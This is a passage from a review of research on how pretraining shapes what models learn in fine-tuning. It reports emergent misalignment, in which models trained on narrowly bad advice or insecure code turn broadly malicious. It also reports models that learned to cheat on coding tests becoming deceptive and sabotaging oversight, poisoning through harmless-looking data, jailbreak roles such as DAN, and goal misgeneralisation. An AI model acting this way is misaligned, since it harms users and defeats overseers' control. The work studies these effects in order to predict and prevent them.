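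Copying the teacher's outputs failed, even though it raised the two poor models' agreement with the teacher on the most likely next token from 81% to 83–84%. Giving the output-matching objective five times as much weight raised generalisation only to about 0.11 and 0.10. This fits the proof by Anguita and colleagues that simple networks with identical outputs can still learn different rules in fine-tuning, although the transformers' outputs were only similar.

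The model with separate groups shows how hard a gap in pretraining can be to repair. In 30 fine-tuning runs on such models, accuracy on mixed groups never exceeded 0.20. Yang and Park then trained such models on the missing relations between the groups before teaching them the new task. The two internal maps moved closer but did not merge, and none of 25 runs passed the 0.205 threshold. Copying the representation of a teacher model that had seen both groups together did join the maps. Ordinary fine-tuning might also join them in a larger model or with much more data, but Yang and Park did not test this.

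Distillation is also limited as evidence about ordinary fine-tuning. It raised the poor models to less than a third of the 0.90 that models reached with true coordinates, and the improvement depended on keeping the teacher's influence during fine-tuning. When Yang and Park removed the penalty after the first stage, model A reached 0.20 and then fell to 0.13, while model B reached only 0.10. Starting fine-tuning with a good representation was therefore not enough for these models, because fine-tuning could undo it.

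### Limiting how fast the representation changes

Models that generalised better tended to change their weights less during fine-tuning (correlation −0.40). Yang and Park suspected that models with poor maps were fitting the training examples by reshaping their representations. To test this, they fine-tuned all 278 models again with a penalty for moving the layer-5 activations away from the model's own earlier activations. They updated this target at intervals, so the penalty limited how fast the representation could change but did not tie it permanently to its starting point.

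Under the penalty, many of the poor models couldn't learn even the kind of question they were training on. Accuracy on these questions ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, whereas under ordinary fine-tuning it had been near the maximum for most models. The correlation between this accuracy and generalisation rose from 0.51 to 0.67. This could help a developer who has no out-of-distribution test data, because if a model can't fit the training task under the penalty, its representation probably doesn't support that task.

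The penalty also made it clearer which models were good teachers. Yang and Park copied the representations of 274 models into the same poor recipient, one at a time. The recipient's generalisation correlated at 0.70 with the teacher's own generalisation under the penalty. In a shorter test with 29 teachers, the recipient's gains did not increase with the teachers' scores under ordinary fine-tuning (correlation −0.21). Ordinary scores depend on both the quality of a representation and how much fine-tuning disrupts it.

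Kumar and colleagues had tried to reduce such disruption by training the output layer first. A penalty on the activations acts throughout fine-tuning, but it does not make up for a poor starting point. In a test on four models with a fixed target, the penalty reduced one model's error on the old distance task from 435 to 183 map units but did not help the other three. A very strong fixed penalty also made good models generalise worse, presumably because some change in the representation is useful.

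### A replication in language models

Yang and Park repeated the distillation experiment on two small public language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Each has ten versions that differ only in their pretraining seed. They fine-tuned the models on text that gave the city where each of 400 invented people lived and the country each city was in. For 240 of the people, the text also gave the country where they lived. They then tested the models on the country of the other 160, which required combining two facts learned separately. Guessing would be right 5% of the time.

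With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across seeds of the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.54 across seeds of the larger one. In the smaller model, copying a strong seed's representation at layer 10 of 12 into the weakest seed raised the weakest seed's accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40. Penalising changes to the weakest seed's own representation at that layer raised its accuracy only to 0.26, so most of the gain came from the strong seed's representation.

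In the larger model, which has 24 layers, Yang and Park tried 24 combinations of teacher, recipient, layer and penalty strength at layers 20 and 22. In 22 of the combinations, every run with a teacher beat every run that used the recipient's own representation as the target. Copying the teacher's layer 16 added little. Copying the teacher's outputs again left accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, although the recipient and teacher came to agree on 92% to 96% of next tokens.

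These results make it less likely that the effect is specific to maps of cities. But the replication covers only one kind of reasoning, and both models are tiny by current standards. The reported accuracies are also the best each run reached during fine-tuning.

### Why a probe ranks relations better than seeds

Yang and Park also tested whether a probe could predict which seeds would generalise well. They gave each pretrained model 2,500 questions from the new task and trained a linear probe to read the correct angle from the activations at the equals sign, where the model would begin its answer. The 10% of models with the best probe readings included 7 of the 15 that later generalised well. A random 10% would include one or two.

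However, the probe missed more than half of the 15 good models, and 20 of the 27 models it selected were not among them. Its correlation with generalisation after ordinary fine-tuning was 0.32. Because there were so few good models, the statistics do not establish that the probe selects them better than pretraining loss does. General measures of the representation, such as how many directions it uses, had correlations of at most 0.16.

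These figures are compatible with the correlations of about 0.9 that Mehri and Schütze found across 70 relations within one model. Some of those relations are far easier to read than others. The 278 models had all trained on the same data and faced the same new task, so they probably differed less in readability. A narrower range weakens a correlation even when the underlying relationship is the same. If the spread in readability fell to a quarter of its size and the random scatter in outcomes did not change, a correlation of 0.90 would drop to 0.46.

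The tasks also differ. The continent probe measures exactly the property that determines the new label, and the test places are much like the training places. The angle task requires a calculation over four cities, and its test combines groups that the fine-tuning examples kept apart. A model could map each group accurately, and so do well on a probe trained within groups, without placing the two maps correctly relative to each other.

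Part of the gap arises because fine-tuning changes the representation. With the penalty on those changes, the correlation between the probe's score and generalisation doubled to 0.64. A probe describes the representation before fine-tuning, so its predictions get worse the more the representation changes. The language models in the relabelling experiment were much larger and trained at a learning rate 20 times lower. This may have kept their representations closer to where they began, but Mehri and Schütze did not measure it.

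Two models can also give the same probe accuracy and still organise the information differently. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, demonstrated this in a simulation where each input encoded a point on a square. Once a network with random weights had about 100 units, a linear probe could recover the point's coordinates almost perfectly. Kutluozen and colleagues then reversed the prediction and measured how much of the variation in the activations the coordinates could explain, the same kind of measure that Lampinen and colleagues used for the strength of a feature.

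In networks with 1,024 units, the results were:

| Network | Accuracy of the probe (R²) | Variation explained by the coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | about 1 | about 20% |
| Trained | 1.00 | 78% |
| Trained with a strong penalty on large weights | 1.00 | 99% |

In the random network, the remaining variation bent the flat square into a curved surface, but the probe ignored this curvature. The curvature could matter on new inputs. In the smaller random networks, a probe trained on part of the data sometimes failed on out-of-distribution points, though it worked in the largest.

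Kutluozen and colleagues did not fine-tune their networks for new tasks, so their results don't show whether their measure separates good seeds from bad ones. Yang and Park's interventions show that something in one layer's activations affects later generalisation, a causal claim that no probe could support. But they acknowledge that they don't know which property of a representation makes it good, and predicting generalisation also requires knowing that.

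### Choosing between pretrained models

Developers who adapt an existing model often have several versions to choose from and usually pick the one with the best test score. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, tested an alternative on image classifiers. They measured how many directions the representations of a single class vary in, giving more weight to the images that matter most for telling classes apart. They also measured how efficiently the network compresses that variation. Low values on both measures suggest that a network has specialised too narrowly in its original classes.

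Chou and colleagues applied these measures to 20 network designs, each with two public sets of ImageNet weights. The newer set always had the higher ImageNet accuracy. For each set, they trained a new output layer on nine other image collections, such as flowers, cars and aircraft. Where the two geometric measures agreed on which set was better, that set performed better on the new collection in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. The paper gives 37% for choosing by ImageNet accuracy, but that figure matches 67 of all 180 comparisons. On the same 126 comparisons, the published results give about 32%.

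The method was right in only 5 of 18 comparisons on the two largest vision transformers. It also applies only to new classes. When Chou and colleagues kept the classes the same and corrupted the images with noise or blur, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. A network that discards variation within its known classes may lose features needed for new classes, but those features matter less if the classes stay the same.

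Munn and Wei (2025), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, start from the weights instead of the representation. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. They reason that a checkpoint will be easy to adapt if many nearby settings of the weights do well on the new task. Their criterion is the free energy,

F = −log ∫ exp(−m K(w)) φ(w) dw,

where the integral covers only weights w near the checkpoint, m is the number of fine-tuning examples, K(w) is the loss on the new task and φ(w) is a prior over weights. This is the negative logarithm of the Bayesian evidence, restricted to one neighbourhood, and lower values are better. For large m, it is approximately

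F ≈ m K* + λ log m.

K* is the lowest loss in the neighbourhood. The local learning coefficient λ measures complexity and is smaller when low-loss weights fill more of the space around the best ones.

Of two checkpoints with the same loss, the criterion therefore favours the simpler one. It can also favour a checkpoint with a higher loss, especially when fine-tuning data are scarce, because complexity then matters more relative to loss. Suppose checkpoint A has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 50, while B has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 80. With 1,000 examples, the free energy is about 455 for A and 653 for B, so A is better. With 100,000 examples, it is about 11,576 for A and 10,921 for B, so B is better.

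Developers often don't know the new task during pretraining, so Munn and Wei calculate the free energy on the pretraining data instead. They prove that this pretraining free energy bounds the free energy on the new task if the pretraining data cover everything in the new data and the checkpoint is no more complex on the new task than on the pretraining task. The bound is useless if, for example, the pretraining images show only horses and the new ones show only cars.

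To test the free energy criterion, they pretrained ResNet-18 on 64 classes of small photographs and fine-tuned it on 20 others. Across checkpoints trained with different settings, the correlation between free energy and accuracy was −0.82 with all the fine-tuning data and −0.89 with only five examples per class. The next best measure, the complexity of the learned function, had correlations of −0.77 and −0.44.

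In principle, this criterion suits the problem that Yang and Park found, because it can distinguish between models with equal pretraining loss. But Munn and Wei varied settings such as the learning rate and batch size, and their main comparisons averaged over five seeds. Yang and Park tried other measures on their 278 models, but not free energy. Estimating free energy also requires sampling many sets of weights around each checkpoint, which is still difficult for models with tens of billions of weights.

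## Why narrow fine-tuning can change behaviour broadly, and how far this can be predicted

The features in the experiments so far were mostly properties of an input, such as an object's colour or a city's continent. A chat model also has dispositions, such as how honest or cautious it is, and fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can change these in situations the dataset never covers. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on bad advice about car maintenance. "Give bad advice about cars" fits every training example, and so does "give bad advice about everything". The training set is ambiguous, like the red circles and blue squares, and developers can find out which rule the model has learned only by asking it about other subjects.

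### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can learn a broad rule from narrow training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model since superseded, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code containing a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data.

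Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and tested it on eight kinds of advice, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions and sets of correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then asked the fine-tuned models 44 of Betley and colleagues' questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. One model trained on wrong car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

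Models trained on the correct answers, which served as a control, did not become misaligned, so neither the subject matter nor fine-tuning itself was the cause. All the sets of wrong advice caused misalignment to a similar degree, and more than insecure code did. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice, perhaps because the obviously wrong advice led to more absurd answers, which the grading excluded as incoherent. The effect can also occur in small models. Wang and colleagues cite work by Edward Turner and colleagues in which a model with 14 billion weights had a misalignment rate of 40% while 99% of its answers stayed coherent.

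Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect answers on the same subject. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but with code it appeared only once 75% of the data was insecure. The model would need good answers on other subjects to learn that bad behaviour should stay within one subject, because the correct examples in these mixtures cover the same subject as the bad ones.

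In another experiment, Wang and colleagues supplied such examples afterwards. They took the model trained on insecure code and trained it for 35 steps on correct health advice, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.5%. Retraining on secure code instead reduced it to 0.1%. The model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, as one would expect if good health advice ruled out "act badly everywhere" but gave little evidence about how to write code.

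Not all flawed training has this effect. Models that learned to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but showed no misalignment on the 44 questions. Fine-tuning on ordinary text written by people produced broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

### Harmless-looking data

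Harmless training data can also make a model generalise in unexpected ways. In later work, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to name birds using outdated names from the 19th-century naturalist John James Audubon. These data fit both the rule "use old names for birds" and the rule "answer like someone from the 19th century". According to *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), they reported a broad 19th-century persona in GPT-4.1, a much weaker effect in an open model, and no significant effect in the small open model Qwen3-8B. The same data can therefore lead different pretrained models to learn different rules.

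A filter for harmful content would pass all of these examples. Diluting them may not help either, since *Homeopathic Learning* found that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. The share of odd examples in a dataset therefore does not reliably predict what the model will learn from it.

### Characters learned in pretraining

One explanation for these results is that models learn many characters in pretraining and fine-tuning selects among them. Web text has many kinds of author and speaker, and to predict it well, a model has to work out what kind of person is speaking. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a chatbot user is talking to something like a character in a story the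 model generates. This would explain some behaviour that developers probably didn't intend. For example, Claude once told employees it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie, according to Anthropic's summary of the proposal, *The persona selection model*.

In the Bayesian terms used earlier, suppose a pretrained model gives almost all its prior weight to an ordinary assistant, 1 part in 1,000 to a generally malicious one, and 1 part in 100,000 to one that is malicious only about cars. Both malicious characters give a certain kind of bad car advice with probability 0.5, and the ordinary assistant gives it with probability 0.01. Each example of this advice multiplies the odds of either malicious character against the ordinary one by 50. After three examples, the generally malicious character is about 125 times as likely as the ordinary assistant. It is still 100 times as likely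 as the one that is malicious only about cars, and more bad car advice will not change that ratio because both characters give it with the same probability. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a preference from pretraining could decide between characters that fit the fine-tuning data equally well.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each vector of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection:

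h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, with most of the z's equal to zero.

Here h is the activation vector, each d is a direction, and each z measures how active that direction is. Researchers call these directions features, though they are parts of the model's internal state rather than properties of its input. Wang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text, because they expected that the representations that matter for generalisation form in pretraining. They then searched for features that explain the misalignment:

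1. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and kept 1,000 candidates whose activity had risen.
2. They steered the original model with each candidate by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations.
3. They kept the ten features that most increased misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent, and tested whether subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better.
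4. They read the texts that most strongly activated each of the ten.

The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to bypass a model's safeguards by assigning it a role. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. The increase in the toxic persona feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but Wang and colleagues tested this on the same models they had used to find the feature. The feature also became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad and answers to the 44 questions did not yet show any misalignment.

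Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, provide more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers. Some of its reasoning then referred to a "bad boy persona" or to AntiGPT and DAN, roles that people have used in prompts to get round a chatbot's rules.

Other researchers have traced these representations to pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models, and steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for the sources of the features that controlled misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and agents that do harm.

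A persona vector is a simpler way to represent a trait, introduced by Runjin Chen and colleagues in 2025. Researchers collect responses that show a trait, such as sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), and responses that show its opposite. They average the activations for each group and subtract:

v = average h (trait shown) − average h (opposite shown).

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted such vectors from successive checkpoints of the model OLMo 3. Vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished chat model, although the directions kept changing for some time before they stabilised. The directions therefore existed before the model was trained as an assistant. This supports the selection account's claim that fine-tuning reuses traits from pretraining, but it doesn't show that those traits are grouped into whole characters.

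### Rival explanations

A model doesn't have to lose safety training to become broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on harmful text. Wang and colleagues tested this by repeating their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, this version had a misalignment score of 7% because of a few narrow failings, but it wasn't broadly misaligned. After fine-tuning on wrong advice, it became about as misaligned as the standard model did. Losing safety training may still contribute, since Vetter and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning also suppressed features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant.

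The wrong advice was written by a model instructed to give it, so it might also have carried hidden traces of that model. Fine-tuning could then have copied the model's general attitude along with its errors. The reinforcement learning experiment is evidence against this as a full explanation, because o3-mini still became broadly misaligned when it wrote its own answers and received only a score for each. A score carries much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suggested that broad misalignment is easy to specify because the model already represents it.

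A third possible explanation, which doesn't involve characters, is that fine-tuning shifts a model's activations in the same direction whatever the prompt, so the new behaviour appears everywhere. For example, if a model's frozen representation encoded "harmful answer" three times as strongly as "harmful answer about cars", 90% of what the model learned from bad car advice would carry over to other subjects, just as colour supplied 90% of the output in the earlier example.

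Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found moderate to high overlap between the shifts in activations on training prompts and on test prompts. Both the character account and the general-shift account predict this. They also varied the learning schedule on one narrow dataset, looking for runs that fitted the data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong examples, so the broad result doesn't seem to depend on one particular schedule. But this was a single search on one dataset, and a narrow solution may still exist.

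The two accounts make different predictions about traits missing from the training data. A general shift towards harmful answers should spread harmfulness, while selecting a character should also bring out that character's other traits. The bird experiment supports the character account, because a list of old bird names contains nothing else about the 19th century. The evidence from bad advice is more mixed. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violations of privacy, while models trained on wrong advice more often gave users harmful advice. No single feature reproduced any model's pattern of misbehaviour. If fine-tuning selects characters, it seems to select a different mixture for each dataset.

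Steering experiments can't show whether the character account is right, because a direction that controls harmful behaviour could represent either a character or a general trait. A more direct test would be to pretrain two otherwise identical models, one of them without stories about villains, and fine-tune both on the same bad advice. If the character account is right, the fine-tuning should have a much weaker or different effect on the model pretrained without those stories. The answer could also change with training methods. *The persona selection model* leaves open whether models will remain like characters as developers use more reinforcement learning, which could produce goals that belong to no character in the pretraining text.

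### How far a behaviour spreads

The spread of a behaviour can be partly predictable even if its cause is uncertain. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five open models with 7 to 14 billion weights to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or to flatter users who asked for legal or medical advice. They varied the learning rate, the length of training, the amount of data and other settings. For each model they measured how often the behaviour appeared on the training subject (p_in) and on other subjects (p_out). The two rates approximately followed

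Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The constants α and β depend on the pair of subjects.

For example, suppose unsafe answers appear on 20% of home-repair questions when they appear on 50% of medical questions, so α is −0.84. Raising the medical rate to 90% would then raise the home-repair rate to about 49% if the slope β is 0.63, or to about 36% if β is 0.37.

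For most pairs of subjects, one line fitted all five models well. Predicting the results of a model left out of the fit was harder, with a median R² of 0.94 for flattery but 0.67 for unsafe advice. One model, OLMo 3, sometimes had a much flatter slope than the others. Changing the usual training settings mostly moved a model along its line, so they reduced the spread of the behaviour mainly by making the model learn less of it.

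The slope did depend on which layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained. When they updated only three neighbouring layers, unsafe behaviour spread less if those layers were near the output. The slope was lower for the last three layers than for the first three in 48 of 50 comparisons. Flattery spread almost completely whichever layers they trained. When they steered one of the models, Qwen2.5-14B, with a direction for unsafe answers, the effect was strongest in the middle layers, but the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. Where steering most easily produces a trait therefore doesn't reliably show where training will make it spread. A simple account in which fine-tuning only strengthens one persona direction doesn't explain this.

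This method can't predict the result before fine-tuning, because it needs the fine-tuned model's behaviour on the training subject. It also needs results from other models to fit the line. It could still save developers from testing every model on every subject.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied whether a behaviour learned under one system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) appears under others, using a measurement from before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four behaviours under 15 system prompts, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. One behaviour was mentioning goblins in every answer. It was inspired by an OpenAI chatbot that had picked up a habit of using creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona and carried it into other conversations.

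For each system prompt, they averaged the untrained model's activations over 10,000 web texts and measured how far this average was from the one under the model's default prompt. They defined narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. For example, a behaviour that occurred 90% of the time under the training prompt and 30% of the time under others would have a narrowness of 60 points. Distance correlated with narrowness at 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. Behaviour tended to spread to other prompts when the training prompt was close to the default, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and to stay with the training prompt when it was more distinctive.

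Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona that influences the model's behaviour under every prompt. To test this, they first trained a model to respond to ordinary web text under a "playful" prompt as it would by default, which reduced the distance to the default from 0.022 to 0.001. When they then taught it new behaviours under the playful prompt, the narrowness of sycophancy fell from 26 points to 6, and that of cheating on coding tests fell from 19 to about zero. For goblins it fell only from 62 to 51. Training the model to imitate other characters under the playful prompt also brought its behaviour there somewhat closer to the default, but usually had a smaller effect. The intervention makes a causal link more likely, but it changes many aspects of the model's answers at once, so it doesn't prove that a single shared persona is responsible.

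### Transfer between 66 values

Developers also fine-tune models to strengthen good traits, and strengthening one can affect others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested how training a model on one value changes its adherence to others. They took 66 values from the document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave. The values include giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding unnecessary warnings, and respecting a user's choices.

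They used four base models, two from the Olmo family and two from the Qwen family, with 7 to 32 billion weights. They trained a separate copy for each value in two ways:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from 5,000 synthetic conversations that showed the value. Liu and colleagues did this for all 66 values.
- In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learned from 4,000 pairs of answers, one of which followed the value much better than the other. Existing preference datasets had enough suitable pairs for only 49 values.

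To compare the two methods, they used the 49 values covered by both. They tested each fine-tuned model on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If a is the base model's adherence to some value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a′ is its adherence after training on another value, the generalisation score is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if adherence rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

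A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 scores 0.5, because training closed half of the remaining gap. One that goes from 0.6 to 0.3 scores −0.5. The scores form a table with 49 rows for the trained values and 66 columns for the tested ones. Since every scenario sets two values against each other, a gain for one often means a loss for another. The scores therefore reflect changes in a model's priorities, and a model with a negative score for a value may still act on that value when nothing conflicts with it.

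Training on a value raised the adherence score for that value by an average of 0.26 to 0.42, depending on the model and method. Effects on other values were smaller but not negligible. For Qwen-3-8B under DPO, for example, the average absolute effect was 0.33 on the trained value and 0.18 on the others.

Liu and colleagues then asked whether these effects could be predicted before training. They tried five ways of representing each value as a vector and, for each, calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of values. A good predictor should give high similarity to pairs with high generalisation scores.

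| Predictor | How it represents a value |
|---|---|
| Description embedding | A text-embedding model's vector for the value's written definition |
| Behaviour embedding | The same embedding model's average difference between answers that follow the value and answers that oppose it |
| Weight difference | The difference in weights between a copy fine-tuned on the supporting answers and one fine-tuned on the opposing answers |
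| Persona vector | The average difference in the base model's activations between the two kinds of answer |
| Gradient direction | The average direction in which DPO on those answers would push the activations |

Similarity between written descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the generalisation scores, while the best activation-based methods reached 0.45. Persona vectors and gradient directions did best overall, and behaviour embeddings fell between them and the written descriptions. Behaviour and description embeddings were both text embeddings and neither used the model's activations, so much of the improvement must come from comparing examples of behaviour instead of definitions.

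A method based on cosine similarity could be expected to reach a correlation of at most 0.89. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, but transfer need not be, since training for honesty might affect tact more than training for tact affects honesty. Liu and colleagues estimated this ceiling by averaging the transfer scores for the two directions and correlating the averages with the original scores. A correlation of 0.45 is well below the ceiling and accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ranks. It shows that the pretrained representation contains useful information about transfer, but a developer could not rely on the method to rule out a particular side effect.

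Liu and colleagues tried calculating the vectors from the actual DPO training pairs instead of general examples of each value. This improved persona vectors slightly, by an amount that could be chance, and made gradient directions worse. A mismatch between the examples and the training data therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause of the limit on prediction.

Results from another model were a much better guide. Generalisation scores from different base models correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 under DPO and 0.87 to 0.94 under supervised fine-tuning. Between the two training methods, the correlations were only 0.58 to 0.69, even for the same base model. In this experiment, the choice of training method and data mattered more than the choice of model. A developer could therefore learn more about a 32-billion-weight model by running the same training on a 7-billion-weight one than by comparing vectors.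 The scores may agree partly because the models shared training data and test scenarios, and because some values may rise or fall under almost any training.

Persona vectors could also help predict whether a model trained on several values at once will return to them after a violation. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3-8B on 64 random sets of six values. They then inserted an answer that violated the set into a conversation, as if the model had written it, and asked the model to continue. Models trained on sets with more similar persona vectors were more likely to return to their trained values (correlation 0.43). Similarity between the values' written descriptions had no significant correlation with this tendency (0.12).

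Finally, they used persona vectors to group 266 values seen in real conversations with Claude into four clusters: care for the user's relationships and emotions, rigour, concern for society, and integrity. This grouping matched the patterns of transfer between the original 66 values better than two existing classifications did, one based on text embeddings and the other on theories of human values.

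### Forecasting from the training data

Vectors for named values can predict how one trait affects another, but a developer usually starts with a dataset whose traits are unknown. One approach is to project the dataset onto persona vectors. For each training prompt xᵢ, the developer compares the activations for the training answer yᵢ with those for the answer ŷᵢ that the model would give by itself:

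shift = average over i of (h(xᵢ, yᵢ) − h(xᵢ, ŷᵢ)) · v / ‖v‖.

If the training answers average 5 units along the sycophancy vector and the model's own answers average 2, the shift is 3 units, which suggests that training will make the model more sycophantic. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, Runjin Chen and colleagues found that shifts towards a persona direction can predict changes in behaviour. The method requires access to the model's activations, and it can detect only traits for which someone has already made a vector, so it could miss a change like the 19th-century persona if nobody thought to look for it.

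Another way to predict the effects of fine-tuning is to put a sample of the training data in the model's prompt and ask it the test questions. This takes little compute, but in-context learning can favour different rules from fine-tuning. A model may become broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on a set of examples, yet show no sign of misalignment when the same examples are only in its prompt.

A forecaster can also predict the result by reading the data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of more than 5,000 forecasting questions. Each question is whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase one kind of failure, by more than harmless fine-tuning would. The benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The datasets include narrow bad advice, harmless questions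 and answers, and real training data with bad examples mixed in. The researchers measured the failures with multiple-choice questions, and tested forecasters on the five most capable models and on datasets not used to build the forecasters.

The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure increased than to a randomly chosen case where it didn't, so random guessing scores 0.5.

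| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model about to be fine-tuned, predicting its own behaviour | 0.448 |
| Leading language models, shown 100 training examples | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model trained on past results | 0.682 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four calculated signals | 0.785 |
| A simple statistical model, given the same four signals | 0.801 |

The four signals are how often each failure appeared in earlier experiments, how strongly the dataset pushes towards that failure, its strongest push towards any failure, and how often the model already fails before fine-tuning. A language model estimates the second and third signals by reading the dataset. The statistical model's predictions depended almost entirely on the third. This fits the idea that fine-tuning changes a model's character broadly, since knowing that a dataset encourages some bad behaviour was more useful than knowing which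 one. The model's failure rate before fine-tuning was a poor predictor by itself, with an AUROC of 0.41.

A forecaster can rank cases well and still give inaccurate probabilities. The failure increased in about 22% of the test cases, so a forecaster that knew this rate and always answered 22% would have an average squared error of about 0.17. The statistical model's error was 0.134. With the same signals, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the statistical model, but its error was 0.206, which is worse than always answering 22%.

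Chen and colleagues also used the signals to decide which training examples to remove. Filtering a real dataset this way often reduced misalignment on the multiple-choice test, but the benefit in open conversations was unclear. The forecasts might also be less accurate for open conversations. The benchmark covers only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples at a time.

Models may still have useful knowledge about themselves, despite their poor self-forecasts. The models predicting their own behaviour were weaker than the leading models used as outside forecasters, and forecasting was hard for those too. Training might also improve a model's self-forecasts. Developers can fine-tune one copy of a model on a dataset and record its answers to unrelated questions. They can then train another copy to give the same answers when given only examples from the dataset in its prompt. After training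 on many datasets in this way, the second copy may be able to predict the effect of a new one without any further fine-tuning.

In a preliminary trial on bad advice in 100 subjects, a model with 4 billion parameters learned to predict changes in behaviour better than simple baselines, while one with 0.5 billion did not. But people who have seen a few cases of emergent misalignment can easily guess that bad advice on one subject will spread to another. The trial did not establish whether a model can predict changes that people would not, because small models failed to reproduce the more surprising cases, such as a model adopting a historical persona after training on trivial details.

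## Which goal a model learns when several fit its training

Rewards can be as ambiguous as labels. An agent that earns points for reaching a coin may learn to go to the coin, or to go to the place where the coin has always been. Both goals earn full reward while the coin stays there, but they lead to different behaviour once it moves.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what its reward specifies. An agent can also lose its abilities in new conditions and get stuck or move at random. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralisation more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad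 outcomes, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

To tell these failures apart formally, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

In the first sum, the agent pursues some goal R. In the second, it follows a fixed rule d for reacting to its observations. In both, η is a prior weight. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the reward is low and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average. On a small grid, this test gave a 0.9999 probability of goal-directed behaviour to paths that led reliably to the goal's old location, but only 0.07 to paths that imitated a policy with one memorised route and random moves elsewhere. The sums soon become too large to compute, so in video games Langosco and colleagues inferred the goal from the agent's behaviour.

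Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained a network from scratch for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, with the screen's pixels as its input. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. On test levels with the coin in a random place, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

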